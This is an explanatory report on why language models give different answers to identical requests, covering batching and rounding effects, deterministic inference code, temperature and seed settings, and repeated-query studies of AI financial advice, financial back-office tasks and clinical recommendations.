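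## Experiments on the computing behind identical requests

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt should give identical answers. In 2024 Atil and colleagues tested this by giving each of five models the same eight multiple-choice tests ten times at temperature zero. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3.

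None of the models was repeatable on every test. On some tests, a model's best and worst runs were 5 to 15 percentage points apart. The test closest to professional advice had 282 accounting questions, and GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only 67% of them. At least one run was correct on 89% of the questions, and all ten were correct on 58%. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer every time to 91% of the questions, but its median score was 51%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o.

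Atil and colleagues reached these models through hosted services, so they could only speculate about the cause. But when they ran the smaller Llama 3 on their own graphics chips (GPUs, which run most language models) without the usual speed optimizations, the variation disappeared. This suggested that the variation came from the way commercial servers handle many requests at once.

### Rounding and the order of addition

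Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact sum is 101.2. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. The same thing happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 100 and the second gives 0.8, which add up to 100.8 and round to 101.

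Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero produce 102 different totals when summed in 10,000 random orders. The totals are all tiny, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and bfloat16, the common 16-bit format for its numbers, stores only two to three significant digits.

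Rounding alone can't make two runs differ, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors. In normal use, the steps that produce the next token also don't depend on which of a GPU's parallel cores finishes first. A popular explanation for the differences was that the GPU adds up the cores' results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results matched to the last bit.

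### Busy servers

The batch does change. A server processes many users' requests together to keep its chips busy, and the number in the batch rises and falls as requests arrive and finish. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain how this number affects the sums. When a GPU has only one request, it splits that request's numbers between groups of cores and adds the partial totals, as in the second calculation above. When it has several, each group takes a whole request and adds its numbers from left to right. In the toy example, a server with one request would get 101, and a server with several would get 100.

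No text passes between users' requests. But users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. In 992 responses, the model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and in the other eight it wrote "New York City". Both are true, but from there the model was continuing slightly different texts.

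Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch of text in common.

### How often near-ties occur

Rounding can only change the chosen token if the two leading candidates are almost equally likely. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens, using three small open models and 2.6 million tokens. It defined the margin as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a margin of 4 makes the first token about 55 times as likely as the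 second. But about 1% of tokens, or about three in a 300-token answer, had a margin below 0.1, which means the two candidates were split more evenly than 52.5 to 47.5.

They then ran the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, which add numbers in different orders. Changing the GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063, enough to reverse a split of 51.6 to 48.4. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single type of GPU, where only the make-up of the batches varied, 6% to 25% of repeated answers differed in ten of the combinations and none differed in the other two.

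These figures count changed texts, so they overstate how often the advice would change. Final answers also change, though less often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test moved by up to 9%. Reasoning models were the most sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought.

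Cooper and colleagues also found that the software for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions, so the same prompt gives the model different input on different days. When their tests ran past midnight, this alone made it look as if the hardware had changed the model's text on up to 37.6% of problems. They held the date constant in all their reported results.

### Code that returns identical answers

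Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new code, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab sent 1,000 requests to the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the new code took 55, and an improved version took 42.

Other groups have since made the method easier to use. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for serving open models. In 50 trials of the same prompts under different batching conditions, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced the same output for a given prompt. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average in the two faster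 of the three setups tested, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

One request for a deterministic answer can slow down other people's requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower code, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks for the requests that need deterministic answers. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system throws away the text from that point and continues from the recomputed token. With one deterministic request out of 11, it reached 911 tokens per second.

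Zhao and colleagues keep the fast code and fill every batch with dummy entries until it reaches a fixed size. They also run the first stage of processing separately for each new prompt. Their system served three large open models 15 to 324% faster than the code that fixes the order of addition, and it gave identical outputs for all 32 test prompts on each model. However, the test compared at most eight tokens per answer, whereas the Feynman texts agreed for 102 tokens before they diverged. The main support for the method is a mathematical proof, which assumes that the hardware and software stay the same. Padding also wastes computing when the server has few users. With one active request and a batch size above 64, the system was slower than the code it was meant to improve on.

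Identical requests can also produce different outputs when a provider runs them on different machines. *CoRun* does not guarantee identical outputs across GPU types, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that splitting a model over a different number of GPUs can change the output at temperature zero. Using 32-bit arithmetic removes most of the differences between GPU types. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind produced different texts for at most 0.51% of problems. Their own code, which also fixes the order of the sums, produced identical texts in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, one token differed in one problem, and the final answer was the same.

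### What users can control

A hospital or bank that runs an open model on its own machines can get exactly repeatable answers today. It has to run deterministic code or handle one request at a time, because changes in batching can alter the answer even at temperature zero. It also has to set the temperature to exactly zero or fix the seed, and keep the hardware, software version and any inserted date the same. Without a fixed seed, a temperature close to zero isn't enough. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models run locally and found that they were perfectly repeatable at temperature zero. At 0.05, an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B placed different medical orders across five identical runs in 11 of the 21 tasks in which it ordered anything. Such variation is possible because a temperature of 0.05 turns a 52 to 48 split between two options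 into only 83 to 17.

Several of the strongest hosted models no longer let users set the temperature, and services that offer the same model can handle the setting differently. Anthropic's service rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that changes the temperature from its default. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting for Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A researcher who requests temperature zero for Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter will therefore get an answer at the default temperature, without an error message, and could mistakenly publish it as a temperature-zero result.

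The rules also make models harder to compare. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested eight models on removing identifying details from children's cancer records. They ran seven at temperature zero but couldn't use that setting for Opus 4.8 through Amazon's service.

The rules on temperature can also differ within one family of models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error message saying the model supports only the default value of 1. According to the same thread, the chat version of GPT-5 accepted a temperature setting.

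A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator. Runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers, so they can match even when the temperature is above zero. Some hosted services don't let users set a seed, and a seed can't undo rounding differences. Suppose "restart" has a probability of 60.0% on one machine and 60.1% on another, and the software chooses "restart" if the random number is below that probability and "hold" otherwise. A draw of 0.6005 then gives "hold" on the first machine and "restart" on the second. SGLang's deterministic mode addresses this by using a seed for each request and adding numbers in a fixed order.

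People who use an ordinary chat page generally get neither a seed nor a temperature setting.

### What identical answers can hide

A model that gives "restart the apixaban" a probability of 60% and "hold" 40% recommends restarting every time at temperature zero. Rounding would hardly ever change this, because the two options differ by 0.41 in log-probability, more than six times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs. The model therefore gets a perfect repeatability score even on an ordinary server, and the doctor never learns that it would have recommended holding the drug in two out of five random draws. When specialists disagree about a case, that may be the most useful information she could get from the model.

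This is one reason to be wary of deterministic output as a remedy. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a position paper, argues against deterministic inference and favors keeping the variation visible. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that companies in finance, healthcare and law must be able to reproduce a model's exact response for an audit.

The two aims seem largely compatible. A bank could put a client's question to a deterministic server with ten different seeds and record each seed and answer. The ten answers would show how much the model's responses vary, and an auditor could later regenerate any one of them exactly, provided the bank can still run the same version of the model. This takes ten times as much computing, and the deterministic code is also slower.

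Determinism also guarantees the same output only when the prompt is identical. If the doctor writes "she is 72" instead of "a 72-year-old woman", the model receives different tokens and computes different probabilities, which can change its choice when two options were almost equally likely. A deterministic grading system will always give the same essay the same mark, but it may give a different mark to a copy with one comma moved.

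## Repeated-query experiments on financial advice

OpenAI doesn't let users set GPT-5.2's temperature to zero, so anyone who asks it how to invest gets one random draw from its possible answers. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how much those draws differ when ordinary people write the questions.

### Questions in savers' own words

The researchers recruited 1,000 American adults online and asked each of them to write three messages to an AI adviser: a description of their finances, a request for advice on spending, and a request for advice on investing. After removing messages that were too vague or seemed to come from an AI, they kept 952 people. The remaining messages still gave little detail. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the requests 27, and only 34% of the descriptions gave a dollar amount. One 25-year-old wrote about earning around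 $75,000 and paying $1,700 a month in rent, and asked where to put money "now that interest rates are going down".

GPT-5.2 answered in at most 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into numbers: how much to spend that year, and how much to put into bonds, stocks and other risky assets. Choukhmane and colleagues ran each person's messages through both steps five times and calculated the standard deviation of the results. The median standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points for the share of wealth in stocks and $3,220 for annual spending.

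The variation could have come from GPT-5.2's advice or GPT-5 Mini's translation of it, so the researchers also kept one answer fixed and had GPT-5 Mini translate it five times. The median standard deviations fell to 1.6 points and $335. Because variances add up, squaring the standard deviations gives a rough estimate of the translation's contribution, about 6% of the variance in the stock share and 1% of the variance in spending. Nearly all of the variation came from differences in GPT-5.2's advice.

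A translation can be repeatable and still be wrong. In a worked example from Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommends that a 26-year-old invest 15 to 25% of gross pay and move $300 to $600 a month into a "fun" account for spending. The translation puts $12,445 into stock funds, which is 20% of the client's after-tax pay, although the advice was based on gross pay. It also puts $5,400 into bonds, which equals twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the monthly range for the fun account. If that is where the figure came from, the translation counted spending money as savings.

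The 6.5 points may also understate how much the advice varied. In the researchers' lifetime simulations, GPT-5.2 tended to tell people where to put new savings and seldom told them to rebalance what they already owned. If someone has a large portfolio, contradictory advice about this year's savings therefore hardly changes the overall share in stocks.

The repeated-query figures come from GPT-5.2 alone. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice on average, but their advice may have varied more or less from run to run than GPT-5.2's did.

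### One number for a complete profile

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts resembling the questionnaires that most financial apps ask clients to fill in. The prompts described 800 real households from the US Survey of Consumer Finances. A typical profile describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, a household income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets. It ends with how much financial risk the client is willing to take, chosen from four options ranging from none to substantial. The model had to reply with a single number, the percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks.

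In October 2026 the researchers gave these profiles to seven current models. They sent the prompts for the first 200 households twice, and the recommended stock share differed between the two runs by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the model.

Bakshi and colleagues also used the survey to test a second kind of inconsistency, which starts with the client. The same people answered the same risk question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. The researchers kept each household's 2007 finances, replaced the 2007 risk answer with the 2009 one, and asked the models again.

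| Model | Same prompt twice | 2009 risk answer, all households | 2009 risk answer, households that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

*Average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points (mean absolute difference).*

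When the risk answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most repeatable of the seven models when the prompt stayed the same, but its advice moved the most when the risk answer changed. A company that tested it only by repeating prompts would conclude that its advice was extremely stable.

These swings changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt in three ways or requested a temperature of zero. The temperature result is weak evidence because they sent their requests through OpenRouter, and some providers may not apply the setting to reasoning models.

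Some of the clients may really have changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But the average answer barely moved, and the researchers found a similar effect without a crisis. They had 171 people in Basel and Berlin rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then rate it again six months later. Replacing the first rating with the second changed the advice by 11 to 18 points on average, about as much as in the American survey.

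### Advice that hangs on the risk answer

The models followed something close to a rule that converts risk tolerance into a stock share. Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households to the models eleven times each, changing only the household's risk tolerance, from 0 to 10. Going from 0 to 10 raised the recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for all 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. Real households' stock holdings depend far less on risk tolerance. Judging by those holdings, the same 100 households would have between 26% and 37% in stocks across the whole scale.

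Other researchers have found the same pattern in older models. *One Size Fits None* gave GPT-4o 1,000 invented client profiles, fitted simpler models to its recommendations, and found that the recommendations behaved like decision trees built on a few rules of thumb. Letting GPT-4o use software tools only partly solved the problem. Bakshi and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, in which a language model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as advice from professional and lay human advisers. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, the comparison found a good deal of randomness in the model's advice.

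The advice can still be suitable on average. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 types of investor and found that the models could generally give suitable advice that took account of who was asking. A rule based on risk tolerance will produce that result, since it gives cautious people cautious portfolios. Such a rule also explains why a model can give the same number every time for the same input, but a very different one for a client who ticks the neighboring box.

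Human advisers also vary, though for other reasons. In *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professional and lay advisers how much hypothetical investors should put into risky assets, and the answers depended partly on the adviser's own characteristics and portfolio. Similarly, *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, in each country's language, and found that the advice differed between models but was nearly the same across countries.

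Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much advice should change when a client's answer to the risk question changes. They use test theory, which treats each answer as a true attitude plus noise. The correlation between people's 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, and the other facts in the profile predict 21% of the variation in answers. The share of an unexpected change that reflects the person's real attitude is then (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.33. An adviser who accepted this estimate would treat a client whose answer moved one level on the scale as having moved a third of a level.

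By this standard the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The estimate rests on strong assumptions, chiefly that the changes in people's answers were noise. If the risk question were much more reliable than the survey suggests, with a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by about the right amount and the other six models would still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The overall swings were largest for clients under 40, averaging 20 points, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over.

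### Warning the model, or asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues tried to reduce the swings in the models' recommendations by warning them that the answer is unreliable. The added line in the prompt said that about four in ten people choose a different statement when they answer again a couple of years later. The swings shrank by 4 to 9 points for six of the models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

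The warning had the bad side effect of pulling clients toward a middling portfolio. The average stock allocation rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. This helps a client who ticked the wrong box but overrides the stated preference of a retiree who really can't bear losses, and the model can't tell the two apart from a single answer.

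A human adviser would ask a client why their risk answer had changed. To test whether the models would ask too, the researchers showed them the client's earlier risk answer and a new one, one level away, for 200 of the households. In half of the scenarios, a client who is asked says they misread the options and the earlier answer still holds, and in the other half the client says the change is deliberate.

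When models gave advice at once, they had no information to distinguish clients who had misread the question from clients who had changed their minds, and they moved the stock share by an average of 33.5 points for both. With the noise warning, they moved it by about 18 points for both, so the warning reduced the response to real changes as much as to mistakes. When the models first asked whether the change was deliberate, the stock share moved by only 1.9 points for clients who had misread the question and by 36.8 points for those who had changed their minds. The 1.9-point shift is about as low as it could go, because repeating the same prompt in this test gave answers 1.1 to 4.3 points apart, depending on the model.

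Putting the question and the client's reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the information seems to matter more than the conversation. But the researchers wrote the replies and made them clear. Real clients may not know why they answered differently, and an AI adviser may not ask.

### Why the run-to-run figures differ

For repeated prompts, Choukhmane and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6.5 points, while Bakshi and colleagues report a mean absolute difference of 0.6 to 4.2 points between two runs. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute difference is 2/√π, or about 1.13, times the standard deviation. The 6.5 points then become about 7.3, which widens the gap between the studies.

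The conversion is approximate, because the models tend to give round numbers and their answers aren't smoothly distributed. In the earlier example, where six runs recommended 60% in stocks and four recommended 70%, the two measures were nearly equal. The 6.5 is also a median across people, while the other figures are averages across households. A few people with very erratic advice would raise an average but not the median, so the true gap is probably even larger.

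The form of the answer is a better explanation. A model that must reply with one number makes its recommendation in a token or two. In 200 words of free text, GPT-5.2 could choose a different emergency fund, savings rate or mix of accounts each time, and each choice changes the stock share that the text is translated into. For example, an emergency fund of six months' expenses instead of three leaves less money for stocks.

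By a keyword count, only 40% of savers' investment requests mentioned risk preference, whereas every profile from Bakshi and colleagues included an answer to the risk question. If the recommended share depends mainly on risk tolerance, a model that doesn't know the saver's tolerance has to assume one, and its assumption may change between runs. Missing income or savings figures may matter less, because *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models failed to take the household's balance sheet into account even when the prompt stated it.

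The two studies also used different models, and neither varied these features one at a time while repeating the prompts, so their separate effects are unknown. Choukhmane and colleagues did test a version in which GPT-5.2 received each person's full finances and gave numbers directly. The average advice hardly changed, but the spread across runs could still have been very different.

The 6.5-point figure is more relevant to someone typing a question into a chat window. The smaller figures apply to an app that collects a complete questionnaire and asks the model for a single allocation.

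### Back-office tasks

Banks and researchers also use language models for work that clients never see, such as labeling sentences in company reports. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) repeated five such tasks 50 times over 50 days, with different seeds, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all now old models.

The simplest tasks were very repeatable. When GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini judged whether sentences from annual reports made statements about the future, all 50 runs agreed on over 92% of the sentences. Kappa was above 0.93 on this task and above 0.94 for judging whether a text's tone was positive or negative. Sorting sentences from the Federal Reserve's policy statements into several categories was harder, with kappas from 0.86 to 0.91, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4o-mini on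 this task. Forecasts of company earnings varied substantially between runs, except with GPT-4o.

Summaries of company reports varied in length by 8 to 15% on average. Their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.94, which Wang and Wang take as evidence that the content was stable. This evidence is weak because such scores stay high even when one text contradicts another.

The models were also compared with financial experts who had judged the tone of news sentences. Even on sentences where the experts disagreed, repeated runs of the same model agreed 97 to 98% of the time. However, this compares different people with repeated runs of one model. A fairer test would ask one expert the same question many times, or compare different models.

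In a simulation, Wang and Wang used the length of the summaries as a variable in statistical studies, and 97% of the conclusions were correct despite the variation between runs. Random differences tend to cancel out over thousands of documents, but a client who asks one question about one portfolio doesn't get that benefit.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, used a stricter test. They ran each prompt 16 times and counted two outputs as the same only if the text matched exactly. In one task, the model searched the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase and answered a question from the passages it found. The other two tasks were writing an SQL database query and writing a short client message in a fixed format.

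| Model | Questions on annual reports | Same, at temperature 0.2 | SQL queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

*Share of 16 runs with identical text, at temperature zero except in the third column.*

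The SQL queries were identical for four of the five models, even at a temperature of 0.2. There are few sensible ways to write a simple query, so each token is nearly certain, but an answer drawn from a long report can open in many ways. GPT-OSS-120B's figure of 12.5% means only two of the 16 texts matched.

A model whose text differs from its usual output as much as 17% of the time could still score 100% over 16 runs. The lower scores are noisy too. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's answers about the annual reports matched in 56% of runs when the researchers sent one request at a time, 94% when they sent four at once, and 56% when they sent sixteen.

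### Does the size of the model explain it?

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent, and they call the inconsistency of very large models "an emergent property of model architecture". They recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for all regulated work. The number in a model's name, such as 7B or 120B, usually gives its parameter count in billions.

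Large models don't inevitably give different answers to the same query. Qwen3-235B, which is nearly twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, produced identical texts every time when run on Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic code.

Other experiments don't show a general effect of model size either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shifted between runs on four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found shifts of similar size in all four. None of these comes close to 120 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated multiple-choice questions and found that medium-sized models answered 96 to 99% of them consistently at their best temperature settings, compared with 53 to 79% for small models. Larger models may have seen more of these questions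 in training, which could account for part of the difference.

Another possible explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's result is that it is a reasoning model, the kind most sensitive to rounding differences. The company running the model may matter too. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which GPT-OSS-120B got noticeably different scores on the same mathematics exam depending on which company hosted it. Khatchadourian and Franco ran the model only on IBM's cloud service. The host can't be the whole explanation, because the small Granite model ran on the same service and scored 100%.

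The follow-up paper *Replayable Financial Agents* further undermines the size explanation. An early version claimed that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were 100% deterministic and that the largest models needed 3.7 times as many test samples. The revised version (Khatchadourian, 2026) drops the sample-size figure and reports results that are inconsistent with the first claim. The agents sorted invented transaction alerts and data errors. GPT-OSS-20B, running locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed, gave the same decision in all eight runs for 86% of the alerts and 84% of the data errors. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 100% and 94%.

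That points toward something about the GPT-OSS models, quite possibly their reasoning, but it is only one comparison. Khatchadourian now writes that the models, prompts, software and provider settings all varied together, so the results can't separate their effects. The program that read the agents' decisions also filled in a default label whenever it couldn't find one, which can make runs look more consistent than they were. A bank choosing a model would therefore learn more from repeating its own prompts on its own server than from comparing parameter counts.

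### The same decision by different steps

Newer models usually reach the same decision when a query is repeated, though often not in the same way. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 the same two tasks, with 100 cases and three runs of each. On average, the most common decision in a case accounted for 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's. With three runs, a case that splits two to one scores 67%, so with an average of 95%, the decision could have changed in up to about 15% of cases.

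The agents' steps were far less consistent across runs. For the same two models, the most common sequence of tools accounted for 69% and 67% of runs. When the comparison also included each tool's inputs and outputs, the figures fell to 52% and 45%.

Some of these differences are harmless, such as doing two independent lookups in a different order, but others change the evidence the model finds. In one case about a missing security identifier, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and passed the case to a human each time. In two of the runs, its search of past fixes found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended the same way. In the third, it searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing. An auditor would see the same decision in all three runs, but the precedent supporting it in only two.

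Khatchadourian also had two locally run models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, check 50 pairs of financial records eight times each. Every case required the same four lookups. Apart from one case with unreadable answers, the decisions, texts and lookups were identical in all eight runs. The fixed procedure probably helped, but it's unclear by how much because the test had no version in which the models could choose their own steps.

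## Repeated-case experiments in healthcare

Many hospital decisions have only two options, so any change in a model's recommendation reverses it, whereas a recommended stock share can move by a few percentage points without making much difference to a client. Landon and colleagues tested four such hospital decisions, including the one about the patient with the bleeding ulcer.

The other three patients have equally ordinary problems. A 58-year-old man with heart failure has a hemoglobin level of 6.9, just under the usual transfusion threshold of 7. A transfusion might help him by letting his blood carry more oxygen, but the extra fluid could strain his heart. A 67-year-old man has recovered from pneumonia and wants to go home, but his creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has risen overnight from 1.6 to 1.85. A 67-year-old woman has to stop taking apixaban, a blood thinner, before a procedure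 on her blood vessels. Her doctors could "bridge" the gap with injections of a shorter-acting blood thinner, which would lower the risk of a clot but raise the risk of bleeding.

The researchers submitted each case five times to each of six systems, using the systems' public web pages at default settings, and collected 120 answers. Five of the systems were general-purpose models, and the sixth was OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that was trained on biomedical literature.

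| System | Transfuse now | Restart apixaban | Discharge today | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-o1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenEvidence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All 30 runs | 20 | 17 | 15 | 5 |

*Number of runs, out of five, that recommended each action.*

The five runs were unanimous for half of the 24 combinations of system and patient, split four to one for a quarter, and split three to two for a quarter. By these counts, two runs of the same system on the same patient disagreed 25% of the time on average. Answers from different systems disagreed 47% of the time, and the systems' majority recommendations conflicted for every patient.

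The pneumonia case shows that asking one system the same question repeatedly may not reveal disagreement between systems. Fifteen of the 30 answers recommended sending the man home, yet four of the six systems gave the same recommendation all five times. GPT-4o always recommended sending him home, and GPT-o1 always recommended keeping him in hospital. Gemini gave the same recommendation each time partly because it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in every answer.

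OpenEvidence was the only system to give consistent recommendations for all four patients. Its answers were short and sounded authoritative, while Grok's were by far the longest and the least consistent. Six systems are too few to show that long answers cause inconsistency, and five identical answers are only weak evidence that a system is stable. Landon and colleagues also found that no system's answers mentioned how uncertain these decisions are, so a doctor who read one answer would have had little warning that the next might differ.

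### The ulcer case in detail

Of the 30 answers about the woman with the ulcer, 17 recommended restarting apixaban before she went home. OpenEvidence recommended this every time, GPT-4o and Gemini four times out of five, and Claude never.

GPT-o1 recommended holding the drug in three of five runs and restarting it in two. This suggests that a doctor told to hold the drug would have a 40% chance of getting "restart" by asking again, but with only five runs the true chance could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

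The two-way count also leaves out much of what the patient would actually do. Claude advised waiting one to two weeks and considering low-dose aspirin in the meantime. GPT-o1 suggested a week without the full dose, perhaps with a smaller preventive dose, and a longer hospital stay if possible. Grok would have restarted four to seven days after the procedure that sealed the vessel. OpenEvidence called restarting at full dose "reasonable" but added that the doctor could consider waiting until day seven. Its unanimous "restart" therefore overlaps with Grok's "hold", although the count records them as opposite answers.

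The systems also differed in the evidence they cited. GPT-4o cited a clinical trial and Danish registry data, Gemini cited a web page for the general public, and Claude cited nothing.

Landon and colleagues wrote their cases in the brief style of a busy doctor's query. They suggest, but didn't test, that fuller patient records or a model that asks questions first might reduce the variation.

### Real cancer cases

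*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* used much fuller information. Its 107 cases came from consecutive meetings of one Korean hospital's tumor board, the group of specialists who decide together how to treat each cancer patient. The researchers gave each model a summary of the scans, biopsies and blood tests available before the meeting and asked it to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, monitoring or further tests. They asked about each case four times, in separate sessions on the public chat pages.

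| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Matched the board: first answer | Matched the board: average of four answers | Matched the board: most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 0.74 | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 0.54 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 0.57 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% |
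| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 0.43 | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% |

*The last column leaves out 5 to 10 cases per model in which two answers tied for most common.*

GPT-4o matched the tumor board more often than the more repeatable Gemini 3 Pro only on first answers. When the researchers used all four answers, Gemini 3 Pro matched the board most often, whether they averaged the match rates or took each case's most common answer. They argue that the first answer represents what a clinician would get from a single query, but the other three represent that equally well, so the average of all four is a better estimate. By that average, Gemini 3 Pro was both the most repeatable model and the one that best matched the board, but among the other three models, higher repeatability didn't consistently go with a higher match rate.

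The choice of reference also affects the consistency figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks clearly less consistent than GPT-5.2 when each model's later answers are compared with its first, but the two have almost the same pairwise agreement. Claude's first answers were unusual, matching the board in 48.6% of cases, compared with about 63% for its later answers. If every answer were an independent draw from an unchanged model, chance would typically produce a gap of about four points, so something probably changed between the rounds. The researchers queried Claude over about a month and did not log exact dates, so it is impossible to check whether the model version changed.

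ChatGPT's web page added another source of variation. With GPT-5.2, it sends each question to either a faster or a slower version of the model, and users can't see which one answered.

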